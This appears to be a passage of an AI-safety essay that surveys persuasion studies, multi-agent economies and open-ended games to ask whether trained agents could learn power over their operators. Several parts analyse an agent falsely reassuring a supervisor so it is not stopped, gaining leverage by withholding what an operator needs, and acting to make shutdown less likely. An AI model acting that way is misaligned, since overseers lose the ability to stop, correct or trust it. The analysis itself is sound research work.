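Current models are very persuasive with real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

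Hackenburg and colleagues got these results with general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which they instructed to persuade by giving information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Much of the AI's advantage came from writing quickly. It produced an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

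Tying with coached elite debaters still takes remarkable skill, but the experiment doesn't show how the models acquired it. Their pretraining data included enormous numbers of arguments. Developers also commonly train chatbots on human ratings, which might have made them more convincing as a side effect. The result is strong evidence that these systems can change people's beliefs, but not that they learned how through reinforcement learning.

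### Customers and controllers

The people in these experiments could buy something, change their view of a policy or judge an answer, but none of them could switch the system off during the task or restrict what it was allowed to do. An agent gains much more by persuading someone who can. In the earlier example of an operator who might end the run, a single step that made a stop less likely raised the value of the whole run by about 40 per cent. If the operator's decision depended on her beliefs, a one-step report that reassured her enough to make a stop less likely by the same amount would raise the value just as much, whereas a sale would add its points only once.

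Raters are an intermediate case. Their scores determine how training changes the model, so they have a kind of control over it. But in these experiments a rating is only a number attached to a finished conversation, and no reward depends on the model representing the fact that ratings will change it. A model can therefore learn to get higher scores without representing the rater as someone with authority over it.

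Raters are also harder to target than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general, whereas it may have a user's profile or history. An operator in a real organisation would differ from both, since she might work with the same system for months, read its logs and ask a colleague for a second opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger of AI persuading human auditors, but their participants had no prior experience with the AI and no record of its behaviour to check.

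For the warehouse robot to learn this lesson, the supervisor would have to base her decision about whether to halt it partly on its reports, and halting would have to reduce its crate count. Some supervisors would need to rely on the reports more than others, and some would need to check them against the cameras. The robot could then learn that what it tells a supervisor affects whether it keeps working. Whether it learned to reassure her falsely or to report accurately would depend on how often she checked, how long she remembered, and whether the episode lasted long enough for losing her trust to have consequences for it.

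## Resource control: property, trade and rank that last

A robot can try to get a gate opened by changing the supervisor's mind or by holding on to something that she or another robot needs. A typical collecting game doesn't teach the second method, because each coin disappears when the agent touches it and scores a point, leaving nothing to hold. The agent can become very good at this without learning that having something now can change what others do later.

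Suppose robot A is sitting at a charger and robot B has a flat battery. With a charge, B could deliver 10 more crates. If this is the only charger, B would hand over almost all 10 crates to use it. If B can get to another charger but would lose 4 crates' worth of time on the way, it will hand over at most 4, and if there is a free charger next door, it will hand over nothing. A's hold over B is therefore

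$$\text{value to B of A's charger} - \text{value to B of its best alternative}.$$

Reward can teach A this only if the warehouse contains several things that a collecting game usually leaves out.

| If the environment lacks | the learner can't find out |
|---|---|
| Scarcity | that others will want what it has |
| Possession that others respect or contest | that keeping something takes force, consent or protection |
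| Accumulation over time | that saving now can widen its choices later |
| Exchange | that it can get others to act by giving them something |
| Dependence | that it can ask more of an agent with no alternative |
| Enforced rules | that someone else may decide who keeps what |

### Learning to trade fruit

*Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents could discover trade from scratch. In its simulated world, Fruit Market, ten agents walk around a grid of apple and banana trees for 1,000 steps. They carry the fruit they pick and choose when to eat it, which few reinforcement learning environments allow.

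Half of the agents are Apple Farmers. They pick ripe apples at once but have only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking bananas. They get 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, these chances and rewards are reversed. An Apple Farmer therefore needs about 20 steps at a tree to pick two bananas, but it can pick two apples in one step and swap them for bananas.

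The agents started out not knowing what their actions did, or even that the other moving shapes had goals. They still learned to specialise and to make the swaps that an economics textbook would take for granted. When the researchers made one fruit more plentiful, prices mostly moved in the direction expected from supply and demand.

Trade depended on a seemingly unrelated hunger penalty. Agents lose a point per step if they go more than 30 steps without eating. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, but when Johanson and colleagues removed it, trade almost vanished. Agents ate their fruit so quickly that they carried less than one of each kind on average, which left them nothing to swap when they happened to try making an offer. Apple Farmers also spent most of their effort picking bananas for themselves. The penalty had given agents a reason to keep spare fruit, which let them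 discover that they could trade it.

Trade came back, though more slowly, when the researchers left hunger out but made farmers unable to pick the other fruit, so that an Apple Farmer could get bananas only from a Banana Farmer. Dependence determines how much A can ask for in the charger example, and in Fruit Market it also helped the agents learn to trade.

The learning algorithm also mattered. These results come from agents trained with V-MPO, a policy gradient method from 2019. Trade never developed among agents trained with A2C, the algorithm used to train the agent that pressed the button on the off-switch grid. Eight of the 16 A2C agents never scored above −970, the score an agent gets by standing still and starving.

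### Property that nobody can steal

When two nearby agents in Fruit Market make compatible offers, the program swaps their fruit in a single step, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving its own. Johanson and colleagues also tried simpler actions, such as dropping fruit on the ground or giving it to a neighbour, which would have allowed theft, gifts and debts. The agents barely tried these actions and soon stopped using them. An agent that dropped a banana would pick it up again and eat it, and an agent that received one didn't have to give anything back.

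This is a sensible simplification for studying prices, but it removes much of what property involves. A Fruit Market agent can learn what its bananas are worth to others, but not that it keeps them only because others respect its claim or are stopped from taking them.

Johanson and colleagues describe an earlier environment, Commons Harvest, in which agents do compete over access to a resource. The resource grows back only if agents leave enough of it, and selfish learners tend to destroy it. Agents that have begun to learn typically score worse than agents acting at random. But some learned to keep others out of part of the resource, and sustainable harvesting emerged more easily in these private zones. An agent's reward in this environment depends on controlling what others can reach. The agents may not have understood ownership, though, since driving away whoever comes close could bring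 the same reward.

### Standing between buyers and sellers

Fruit Market also shows how a position can be worth more than the goods an agent produces. In one version, walls divide the map into an apple-rich region, a neutral region and a banana-rich region. Agents can't cross the walls but can trade over them. Agents in the neutral region, which can trade with both sides, earned the most.

To measure this advantage, the researchers cut the number of trees in the neutral region to a quarter. The average reward of the agents there fell only from 1,797 to 973. With a tenth of the trees, they still earned 709, although the trees could no longer feed them.

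With a quarter of the trees, half of the neutral agents became merchants. They could get 3 apples for 1 banana on one side and 3 bananas for 2 apples on the other. A merchant who started with 2 bananas could trade them for 6 apples, then trade those for 9 bananas. For an Apple Farmer, this meant giving up 16 points now for as many as 72 later, minus a small penalty for walking. Merchants earned 22 per cent more than the other neutral agents among the Apple Farmers, and 32 per cent more among the Banana Farmers.

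Merchant trading is the clearest case in these experiments of a learner using goods to get more goods. The agents learned to do it only when they couldn't easily grow enough of their own. No merchants appeared when the region had at least half its trees or when the map had no walls.

A Banana Farmer in the apple-rich region got 3 apples for each banana when the walls were thick enough to stop trade between regions, but only 1 to 1.5 when banana sellers next door could compete. Producers of the rare fruit earned much more behind thick walls than thin ones, so they would have gained by cutting off their neighbours' trade. Wall thickness controlled access to the market and affected reward, but no action could change it, so training gave agents no reason to learn about closing a market.

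### Taxes and the tax collector

Agents sometimes also control resources by enforcing rules on each other. Researchers gave some agents in Commons Harvest a built-in dislike of having less than others. These agents punished the heaviest consumers, who learned restraint. The same method failed in Clean Up, a related game where cooperation requires agents to do something useful, because agents learned from punishment only what not to do.

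*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) puts a single planner in charge of taxing four or ten workers. The workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses that pay 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each 100-step "year", and the program shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner all learn with PPO. The workers try to get more coins for less labour, and the planner tries to improve social welfare, measured for example as equality multiplied by total production.

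Workers with low building skill learned to gather and sell materials, and highly skilled workers learned to buy those materials and build. In the four-worker version, the product of equality and production was 12 per cent higher under the planner's taxes than under taxes set by a standard formula from economic theory.

High earners also learned to reduce their tax by moving income between years. For example, if a tax takes half of any income between 40 and 160 coins and nothing outside that range, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 60 each year, or 120 in total. A worker who earns nothing one year and 320 the next pays only 60. The planner's schedule was similar, with its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and much lower ones just above. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a tax modelled on the American federal system, where rates rise steadily with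 income.

The workers learned a good deal about the tax but may have learned nothing about the planner. Each worker can see the current rates, so it can respond without knowing who sets them or why. Training encouraged this by starting the planner with almost random taxes, so the workers experienced many different rates before the planner began to pursue a goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage over other tax systems depends on workers having no responses outside the modelled actions. A worker can't hide income, bribe the planner or campaign for a lower rate.

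The planner had more opportunity to learn about power because it could change what everyone else earned, sometimes indirectly. When it raised the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income, although neither earned nearly enough to pay that rate. A planner that accounts for such effects is using a real feature of economic dependence. But no worker can remove it from office, so it has nothing to learn about keeping its power.

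### Wealth and rank that outlast an episode

The fruit in Fruit Market and the coins in the AI Economist last at most 1,000 steps, and then everyone starts again. Coins have some use as working capital, because a worker can't bid more than it has, but they mainly count toward its score. Each additional coin adds less to that score, with the 1,000th adding about a third as much as the 10th. In neither world can an agent use its wealth to influence the rules.

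Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a system where wealth carries over from one task to the next. Many copies of a language model, each with different instructions, compete in auctions for the right to take the next step on a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its step earns. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce modified copies of themselves. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a population built on a small Llama model from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent.

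But no agent learned how to use its wealth. The underlying model never changes, and each agent's bid is fixed when it enters, so being rich doesn't let an agent bid more. Wealth only helps the agent survive and have copies. Selection can favour a long-term benefit even when no single agent has learned to plan for it, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training. Qi and colleagues also solved the problem of discovery by design, setting a new agent's bid slightly above its rivals' so that it always wins the first auction it can enter.

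Rank also gives an agent a lasting advantage, but the agent doesn't have to hold anything to have it. Suppose two robots want the same charger, worth 10 points. If both push, each gets the charger half the time, but both always lose 20 points to damage, so each averages −15. A robot that gives way gets 0. A robot therefore does better if it gives way to one that always pushes and pushes against one that always gives way. The rewards don't determine which robot gives way, but what happened in earlier meetings can, so a learner can acquire a rank only if it meets the same robots repeatedly and can tell them apart.

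Rachum and colleagues study ranks of this kind in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It is harder to tell whether a ranking has become part of a society or is only a set of habits in its current members. One test would be to replace the robots a few at a time with untrained ones and see whether the newcomers learn to give way to the same individuals. The robots would have to be equally strong, because otherwise newcomers could work out the same order from strength alone.

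### Economies whose rules can change

Newer simulated economies are much larger. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers 11 types of participant, more than 25 economic problems and up to 10,000 agents. Mi, Yang and colleagues count two types, one problem and up to 10 agents in the AI Economist. *EconGym* also includes much richer forms of dependence than trading fruit. Households can depend on a pension authority for income in old age or on a monopolist for goods, and commercial banks set interest rates within limits imposed by a central bank.

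But EconGym gives each participant a fixed role. Households decide how much to work, spend, save and invest. A bad pension policy can hurt them, but they cannot replace the authority that sets it or take over that authority's role.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, reviewed this field and describe what a less restricted world would need. They write the rules and institutions at time $t$ as $\mathcal{I}_t$ and update them by

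$$\mathcal{I}_{t+1} = \Phi(\mathcal{I}_t, x_{t+1}, \dots),$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new state of the economy and the dots stand for what each agent believes, does and owns. If $\Phi$ always returns the rules it started with, a learner can find out how to profit from them but not how to change them. Rules that depend on what agents own could teach a learner that wealth buys political influence, provided the change comes soon enough to affect its reward.

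Han and colleagues rank simulated economies on six levels, from agents that follow fixed rules to models kept in line with real data. They found that most existing work sits on the lower levels, and that few systems have agents or institutions that evolve. An agent therefore won't learn much more about power just because a simulation has more agents and more realistic markets. A household among 10,000 others may have less opportunity to learn about power than one of four workers, because its choices barely affect anyone else.

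### Rich agents and the people who run them

Every participant in these economies is software. A Banana Farmer with the only bananas nearby has a real advantage over its neighbours, but the researcher who runs the simulation can delete the trees, and nothing in the farmer's observations or rewards relates to the researcher. In Carlsmith's terms, bananas are a form of power only within Fruit Market.

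Adding fictional people to an environment doesn't close this gap by itself. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) labels the power that a player gains over characters in text games, which lets researchers measure behaviour that the game's score doesn't show. But an agent trained only on the score never receives these labels, so it has a reason to gain power over a character only when doing so brings points. The person who decides whether the agent keeps running is also outside the game.

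In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between economies of AI agents that are sealed off from the human economy and those that are "permeable", where events in either economy can affect the other. In a sealed economy, an agent can spend its money only on things inside the simulation. In a permeable one, it might buy computing time or pay for something to happen in the physical world. They expect a large and highly permeable economy to emerge by default as companies deploy more agents.

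An agent can win over a customer or take part in the human economy without gaining power over its operator. An assistant that negotiates a cheaper hotel room, for example, saves money for a user who can still dismiss it. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the tax research, tested an AI tax policy on paid human participants and found that it balanced equality and production about as well as the standard formula. The policy affected what the participants earned, but its training environment included nobody who could withdraw it.

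The charger calculation also applies to operators. Suppose a robot's deliveries are worth 100 points a day to the supervisor, and a replacement would do the same work but leave her 5 points a day worse off. She has reason to concede at most 5 points a day to keep the robot, however productive it is. If no replacement exists, she has reason to concede up to 100. An agent can learn this difference from reward only if it can withhold something its operator needs, some operators have alternatives and others don't, and the operator's concessions raise the agent's score. Fruit Market and the AI Economist contain no operator, so a learner could become the richest agent in either without learning this difference.

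## How close existing open-ended environments come

The traders in those economies had nobody above them. Richer game worlds may come closer, because other agents can trap or wound a learner, and the designers don't plan everything that happens. Researchers call an environment open-ended if it keeps producing new challenges. It can do this by varying its tasks, or by having agents create new problems for each other as they adapt to one another. Researchers call the sequence of challenges that this adaptation produces an autocurriculum.

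To give these environments a fair chance, this section counts any player that can stop or restrict the learner as a form of control. The result would be quite different if a rival cannot stand in for an operator.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues, 2019). Hiders and seekers move around a simulated 3D space with boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gets 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite score. Agents can push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

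The two teams trained with PPO by playing against each other. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders needed only about 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away first. After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything. The researchers hadn't rewarded building, climbing or locking. Each new strategy by one team gave the other a reason to learn a counter-strategy.

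If the rival team counts as a controller, hide-and-seek meets all five conditions. Seekers without a ramp can't get into the shelter, and a lock can last for the rest of the episode and affects which team gets the points. The lesson is also easy to discover. The first 96 of an episode's 240 steps are a preparation phase with no reward, so the hiders give up nothing by building. In the earlier example of an operator who might end the run, the learner gave up three steps of reward for protection. Over the remaining steps of hide-and-seek, the shelter can move the hiders' total reward anywhere between −144 and +144.

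The seekers also experience a simpler kind of control, because the program holds them still during the preparation phase. Like the supervisor who stops every robot at noon, the program does this regardless of how they behave. The hold lasts the same length of time in every episode, so they can learn only how long to wait.

When nothing penalised leaving the play area, hiders sometimes learned to take a box and run away with it indefinitely, so the researchers added a penalty. This is oversight in the ordinary sense, since people watched the agents, disliked what they saw and changed the rules. But the agents encountered only a different reward function. More training wouldn't have taught them where it came from, because they could adapt only through the actions and observations in the game, none of which involved anyone at OpenAI.

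### XLand and AdA

Hide-and-seek agents learn one game. In announcing XLand, DeepMind (2021) said it wanted to overcome this limitation by training agents on a huge range of games so that they could play new ones. The accompanying preprint, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describes 3D worlds with varying terrain, objects and goals. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere or to stay out of another player's sight, and the agent earns reward while it meets the goal. The final agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

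In some of these games, a player carries a gadget that removes another player from the world for five seconds and then returns it to its starting point. A rival can use it to stop the learner, and the learner can reduce the risk by keeping out of range. Using the gadget takes one action, so even a learner that acts at random should discover its effects fairly soon. Whether this affects reward depends on the goal. Removing a rival helps in a race for the sphere but hurts if the goal is to stay close to that rival. Five seconds is short, but being sent back to the starting point may matter for the rest of the game.

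In DeepMind's XLand, players see their own goals but not each other's, which gives them some reason to work out what others want. They keep nothing they gain in a game, because the next task starts in a fresh world. DeepMind also used population-based training, which let agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiments benefit from their effects on later rounds, but an agent in XLand can't influence a later game to its advantage.

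*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a later DeepMind agent that plays in a newer version of XLand with hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. AdA gets several trials at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. It is trained on the total reward across all the trials, so it learns to experiment early and use the results later.

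AdA's designers join several runs into one long episode, which is the change described earlier. This could in principle teach an agent to give up reward in one run to gain control over the next. But the agent keeps only its knowledge when AdA's world resets, so it can't carry control forward. AdA also plays either alone or with a partner that has the same goal and therefore no reason to restrict it.

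### Games in which players remove one another

Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues, 2021), another DeepMind project, is a collection of multiplayer games. Researchers train a group of agents on a game and then test them among unfamiliar players. In two of the games, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, players score by eating apples and can fire a beam that removes another player from the game for a while. The apples and positions reset after each episode, and only the habits training has built into the networks remain.

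Players' interests in these games overlap because everyone does better if the apples keep growing. This makes Melting Pot closer to oversight than hide-and-seek is. A player removed for eating too much can avoid this by eating less, and punishment of this kind taught restraint in the Commons Harvest experiments described earlier. But the punishing agents also compete for the apples, so a learner can't easily tell a penalty for overeating from an attempt to remove a competitor. The learner can also protect itself by firing first instead of eating less.

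Neural MMO (Suarez and colleagues, 2019) imitates massively multiplayer online games. Up to 128 agents share a map, look for food and water, and fight. One attack briefly freezes its target. The original version rewarded agents for staying alive, so being frozen or wounded could lower their reward, and they could reduce the danger by moving away from crowds. The map doesn't reset when an agent dies, and new agents keep arriving.

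Neural MMO's world carries on after an agent dies, but the agent's reward stops, which limits how much the world's persistence helps agents learn about power. If an agent drove its rivals out of a valley before dying, later arrivals might benefit for a long time, but training would not credit the agent for any of that. Suarez and colleagues found that agents trained in larger populations explored more of the map and beat agents trained in smaller ones, which suggests that competition taught them something useful. Later versions added trade and a wider range of tasks.

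### Two versions of Multi-Agent Craftax

Two separate projects in 2025 used the name Multi-Agent Craftax. Both extend Craftax, a fast, simplified game in the style of Minecraft where players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Both train the agents' networks and reward the agents mainly for achievements such as making a first pickaxe, which they can earn again in the next episode.

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested whether competition produces more complex behaviour, as Suarez and colleagues had suggested. They trained four agents with PPO for 100 million steps. In the competitive version, an agent gained 1 point for attacking another and lost half a point when attacked. The agents ended up with fewer achievements than they did without this scoring.

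This bonus would be a poor way to teach agents about control. If two agents attack each other once, each ends up half a point ahead, ignoring any loss of health. An agent is rewarded for attacking whether or not the attack stops the other agent from doing anything, so it doesn't need to learn what a rival can no longer do afterwards.

The agents depended on one another's work. When an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent expected if the four agents had picked tables at random. But the builder couldn't refuse access or ask for anything in return, as if anyone could use any charger in the charger example, so no agent could gain power over another.

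Ye and colleagues also placed a learner beside a trained expert to see whether it would learn by watching. The learner averaged 14.4 achievements per episode, while one that couldn't see the expert averaged 15.4. They conclude that the field needs better algorithms for social learning. But the learner may simply have had very little to gain from watching, since the expert averaged only 15.8. An agent that can do nearly as well alone would have hardly any reason to study anyone else, including an operator.

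The other project, *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), includes a game called Craftax-Coop, in which three agents depend on one another much more strongly. Only the Forager can collect food and water, only the Miner can make pickaxes, and only the Warrior can make the better swords. An agent can ask for a material, and a teammate has 10 steps to hand it over. Agents can also injure teammates. An agent whose health reaches zero keeps its possessions but can't act until a teammate walks over and revives it. The episode continues as long as one agent is alive.

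Craftax-Coop comes closest of the environments here to having an interruption that someone else can lift. A fallen agent can act again only if a teammate revives it, and an agent can improve its chances of being revived by staying near its teammates. But the game shares every reward equally, so an agent gains by reviving a teammate whenever the help that teammate could still give outweighs the time spent reaching it. No agent can gain by leaving another down or by setting conditions for reviving it. The fallen agent therefore doesn't need its teammates' approval and has no reason to learn what they approve of.

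Agents struggled to discover even this simple form of cooperation. After a billion steps, those trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, had learned to pass stone from the Miner to the Warrior for making swords. Agents trained separately with PPO did this less, and those trained with a form of Q-learning didn't do it at all. Sharing food was harder to learn because its effect on health appears only many steps later. Al Omari and colleagues noticeably improved performance by adding a reward for keeping food and water levels up. The hunger penalty in Fruit Market had similarly encouraged trade.

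### Societies of finished language models

In all the environments above, reward changes the weights of the agents' networks. Other simulations run language models whose training has already ended. A model may improve by keeping notes, but it would lose what it had learned if the notes were deleted. These simulations can reveal what a model already understands, but they would become training environments only if someone used the results to update the model's weights.

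Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, made this kind of test from Commons Harvest and Clean Up. Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map resets between trials, while the agents' notes and a record of their experience carry over. They score only by eating apples, can't communicate, and affect one another through a shared river and shared apple trees. The rules are hidden and change from one episode to the next. In the cleaning game, an agent picks up two tools in order from four types, which gives 16 possible pairs, and seven of these pairs each have a different effect on the waste. The number of ways to assign the effects is

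$$16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 12 \times 11 \times 10 = 57{,}657{,}600.$$

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. Almost all improved between the first and second trials of the cleaning game, but every team in the harvesting game eventually used up the apples. In a mixed team, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough, which lowered its own score.

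The 57 million rule sets differ only in which tools remove which waste, and none gives one agent authority over another. XLand's 700,000 games vary the terrain, objects and goals, but never add someone who oversees the players. Despite their variety, neither collection meets the first condition, which requires the control to vary.

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because people direct its agents. It is a persistent society, open to the public, with tens of thousands of language-model agents. The agents need food and rest. They study, work, make goods from fixed recipes, and trade in an automated market where each purchase or sale moves the price. Some jobs require enough study and good enough housing, and agents compete for the places. Money, education and memories persist, so an early advantage can lead to others. Education and wealth were quite strongly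 related, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

A user can give an agent a long-term objective or a short command, which the software stores in the agent's memory. Fan and colleagues found that agents whose users steered them more often showed larger short-term changes in their profiles, the descriptions of their character and outlook. So control is present and varies from agent to agent. The second condition is met only if what an agent does also affects how its user steers it. This seems quite possible, since a user who likes how an agent is doing may well leave it alone. But no reward trains the model to bring this about.

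The society's rules also constrain agents more than its users do. Each action must first pass four checks, covering the agent's physical state, its inventory, the market, and its access to jobs and education. None requires a user's approval. Smaller simulations, such as the 30-household economy in *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), run already trained models in much the same way.

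Trained models can now make substantial progress in open-ended games. *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon* (Hawking, 2026) reports that four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote 2,783 programs and completed Minecraft together in just over a day, for about $520. The result is impressive evidence of planning and cooperation, but the agents' main opponent was a dragon, and although it could kill players, it had no way to give them instructions.

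### What DeepMind is doing with EVE Online

EVE Online looks like the most promising environment on this list. It is a space game, launched in 2003, in which thousands of players share a single universe that never resets. Players form corporations and alliances, run the markets and fight wars. *A New Era* (Hilmar, 2026), a letter to players from the studio's chief executive, also mentions betrayals and scams. Most of what one could learn about power from a game has probably come up there between people.

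On May 6, 2026, the studio changed its name from CCP Games to Fenris Creations and announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind. DeepMind will use an offline copy of the game on a local server "to test and evaluate models in a controlled setting" (Fenris Creations, 2026). The research covers long-term planning, memory and continual learning (acquiring new skills without losing old ones). Google also took a minority stake in the studio. Hilmar told players that the initial research would have no connection to the live game.

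The studio's announcement commits DeepMind only to testing a model in EVE Online. Edge's *For all humanity*, an interview with the studio's chief executive, likewise describes a research programme that isn't primarily about putting AI into the product. Some press reports went further, including Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online*, which relied on a Bloomberg report and said that DeepMind would train its AI on the game. This may turn out to be right. In the announcement, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis calls games "the perfect training ground", and research on continual learning could easily involve updating a model's weights.

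*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), published by DeepMind on August 21, adds a fourth subject to the list, the dynamics of many agents cooperating, competing and negotiating. The work starts in the offline copy and then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game, to study how people and agents can share a persistent world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once their abilities were mature. Moufarek and Bolton mention one finished product, a Gemini-based guide that helps new players using answers from experienced ones. They report no agent trained in EVE Online and no research results from the game.

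EVE's alliances and scams come from its players, so an agent alone in the offline copy would have the ships and star systems but nobody to form an alliance with it or scam it. Neither company addresses this problem in these announcements. DeepMind could fill the copy with AI agents, perhaps based on the player behaviour that, according to Engadget, it plans to study first.

Persistence on this scale is also hard to use in training. Moufarek and Bolton want agents to plan over weeks, months or years. If an agent makes one decision a minute, it makes 43,200 in a month, and the discount factor would have to be about 0.999984 for a reward a month away to count half as much as one now. At 0.99, a reward just one day away counts for about half a millionth of its value. The lasting consequences that make EVE attractive will hardly affect what the agent learns unless the researchers use a much longer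 horizon than usual or let the agent make fewer, larger decisions.

Players of EVE Frontier can program some of the structures they build, and Moufarek and Bolton describe the game as a world whose rules can change. For example, a player could program a gate to let only certain others through. A learner who was shut out would face a restriction that a particular player had chosen and could lift. The simulated economies mostly lacked restrictions of this kind.

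### The five conditions compared

The table counts control by any other player, and its last column shows whether the environment also contains an operator. For simulations that use already trained models, the fourth and fifth conditions don't apply, because the model isn't being trained on a reward.

| Environment | Trains weights? | 1. Control varies | 2. Learner can influence it | 3. Effects last | 4. Reward depends on it | 5. Learner can discover it | Operator? |
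|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | Yes | Yes, by rivals | Yes | For the episode | Yes | Yes, but slowly | No |
| XLand | Yes | In some games | Yes | Usually for seconds | In some games | Probably | No |
| AdA | Yes | No | No | Only knowledge lasts | No | No | No |
| Melting Pot (two apple games) | Yes | Yes, by other players | Yes | For part of an episode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neural MMO | Yes | Yes, by other players | Yes | At most until death | Yes | Yes | No |
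| Competitive Craftax, Ye and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by attackers | Yes | Within an episode | Mostly through a bonus | Partly | No |
| Craftax-Coop | Yes | Yes, by teammates | Partly | For the episode | Yes | Partly | No |
| OpenSocialJax | No | Through shared resources | Yes | Only notes last | – | – | No |
| AIvilization | No | Yes, by users | Possibly | Yes | – | – | Users set goals |
| EVE Online, offline copy | None reported | Depends on who plays | Unknown | Potentially for years | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

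Most of the environments that train weights meet the conditions reasonably well if rivals count. If only an operator counts, meaning someone with the standing to direct, correct or stop the learner, they all fail the first condition, and the other four can't apply. AIvilization has people in roughly that role but doesn't train its agents. The first condition is therefore the one most often missing, probably because the designers built most of these environments to compare how well agents play, and an operator who sometimes stopped the game would make the scores harder to compare.

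### Can a rival stand in for an operator?

One could reply that this definition of control is too narrow. When another agent locks a seeker out of a shelter, the seeker loses something that matters to it, and it can learn to prevent this. Carlsmith's definition of power doesn't require anyone to hold an official position. On this view, agents that spend millions of games being trapped, frozen and shut out are already learning about power, and an operator would just be another agent that can do these things.

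Hide-and-seek can teach an agent part of what there is to learn about power. Even without an operator, the agent can learn that holding an object now limits what others can do later, and that it matters what another agent can see.

But rivals and operators can reward opposite behaviour. In the off-switch example, the robot's average rose from 2 points to 6 when it left the decision to an operator who judged correctly. Suppose it instead left the decision to a rival, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The rival would block the good actions and allow the bad ones, which make up 40 per cent of cases and lose the robot 10 points each, so the robot would average −4. A learner trained only against such rivals would never meet a case in which it does better by leaving someone else in control.

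A seeker and an operator also act for different reasons. A seeker tries to find the hiders however they behave, so predicting it requires knowing its own goal and what it can see. An operator may stop a robot because of how it treats a third party, or because she wrongly believes that it has broken something.

Finally, a rival has to play by the same rules as the learner. In hide-and-seek, the seekers could respond to a locked ramp only with another move in the game, but the researchers could make an entire strategy worthless by adding a penalty. An agent could therefore become excellent at handling opponents without encountering anyone who could change its rewards.

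Some of these objections apply less to games where players' interests overlap. In Commons Harvest, another player may remove the learner for taking too much and leave it alone if it shows restraint, which is quite similar to being supervised. EVE Online goes further, because the leaders of a player corporation can give a member access to shared ships, withdraw that access, or expel the member. These leaders play by the same rules as everyone else but also have authority over other players. If DeepMind's offline copy of the game includes player corporations, an agent that joined one would have someone with authority over it inside the game.

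## Language models: knowledge from text and training among real operators

A game agent learning by trial and error would have to join many player corporations to discover that their leaders can expel it. A language model's training text already covers this, along with bosses, prisons, elections, markets and off switches. Later training may only have to get the model to use what it learned from that text. So if an environment lacks one of the conditions for learning about power, we can conclude less about what a language model will learn there than about an agent that starts with random weights.

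### What predicting text teaches

Pretraining adjusts a network so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Suppose a novel says that the warden shook his head, so the guard left the gate shut. A model will predict "shut" more confidently if it represents that guards take orders from wardens. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, explains why this training should produce more than memorised phrases. A model could memorise one newspaper's wedding announcements, but it can't memorise all the kinds of text it has to predict, and crude statistics about words won't make its predictions accurate enough. Training therefore pushes it towards general principles, including everyday psychology.

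Training a model to predict text is like giving the warehouse robot a huge number of supervisors. The people in books and news reports want different things and often act on false beliefs, which the supervisors in the small grids never did. But the model's predictions don't change what the warden in the novel does, and none of the novel's characters can switch the model off.

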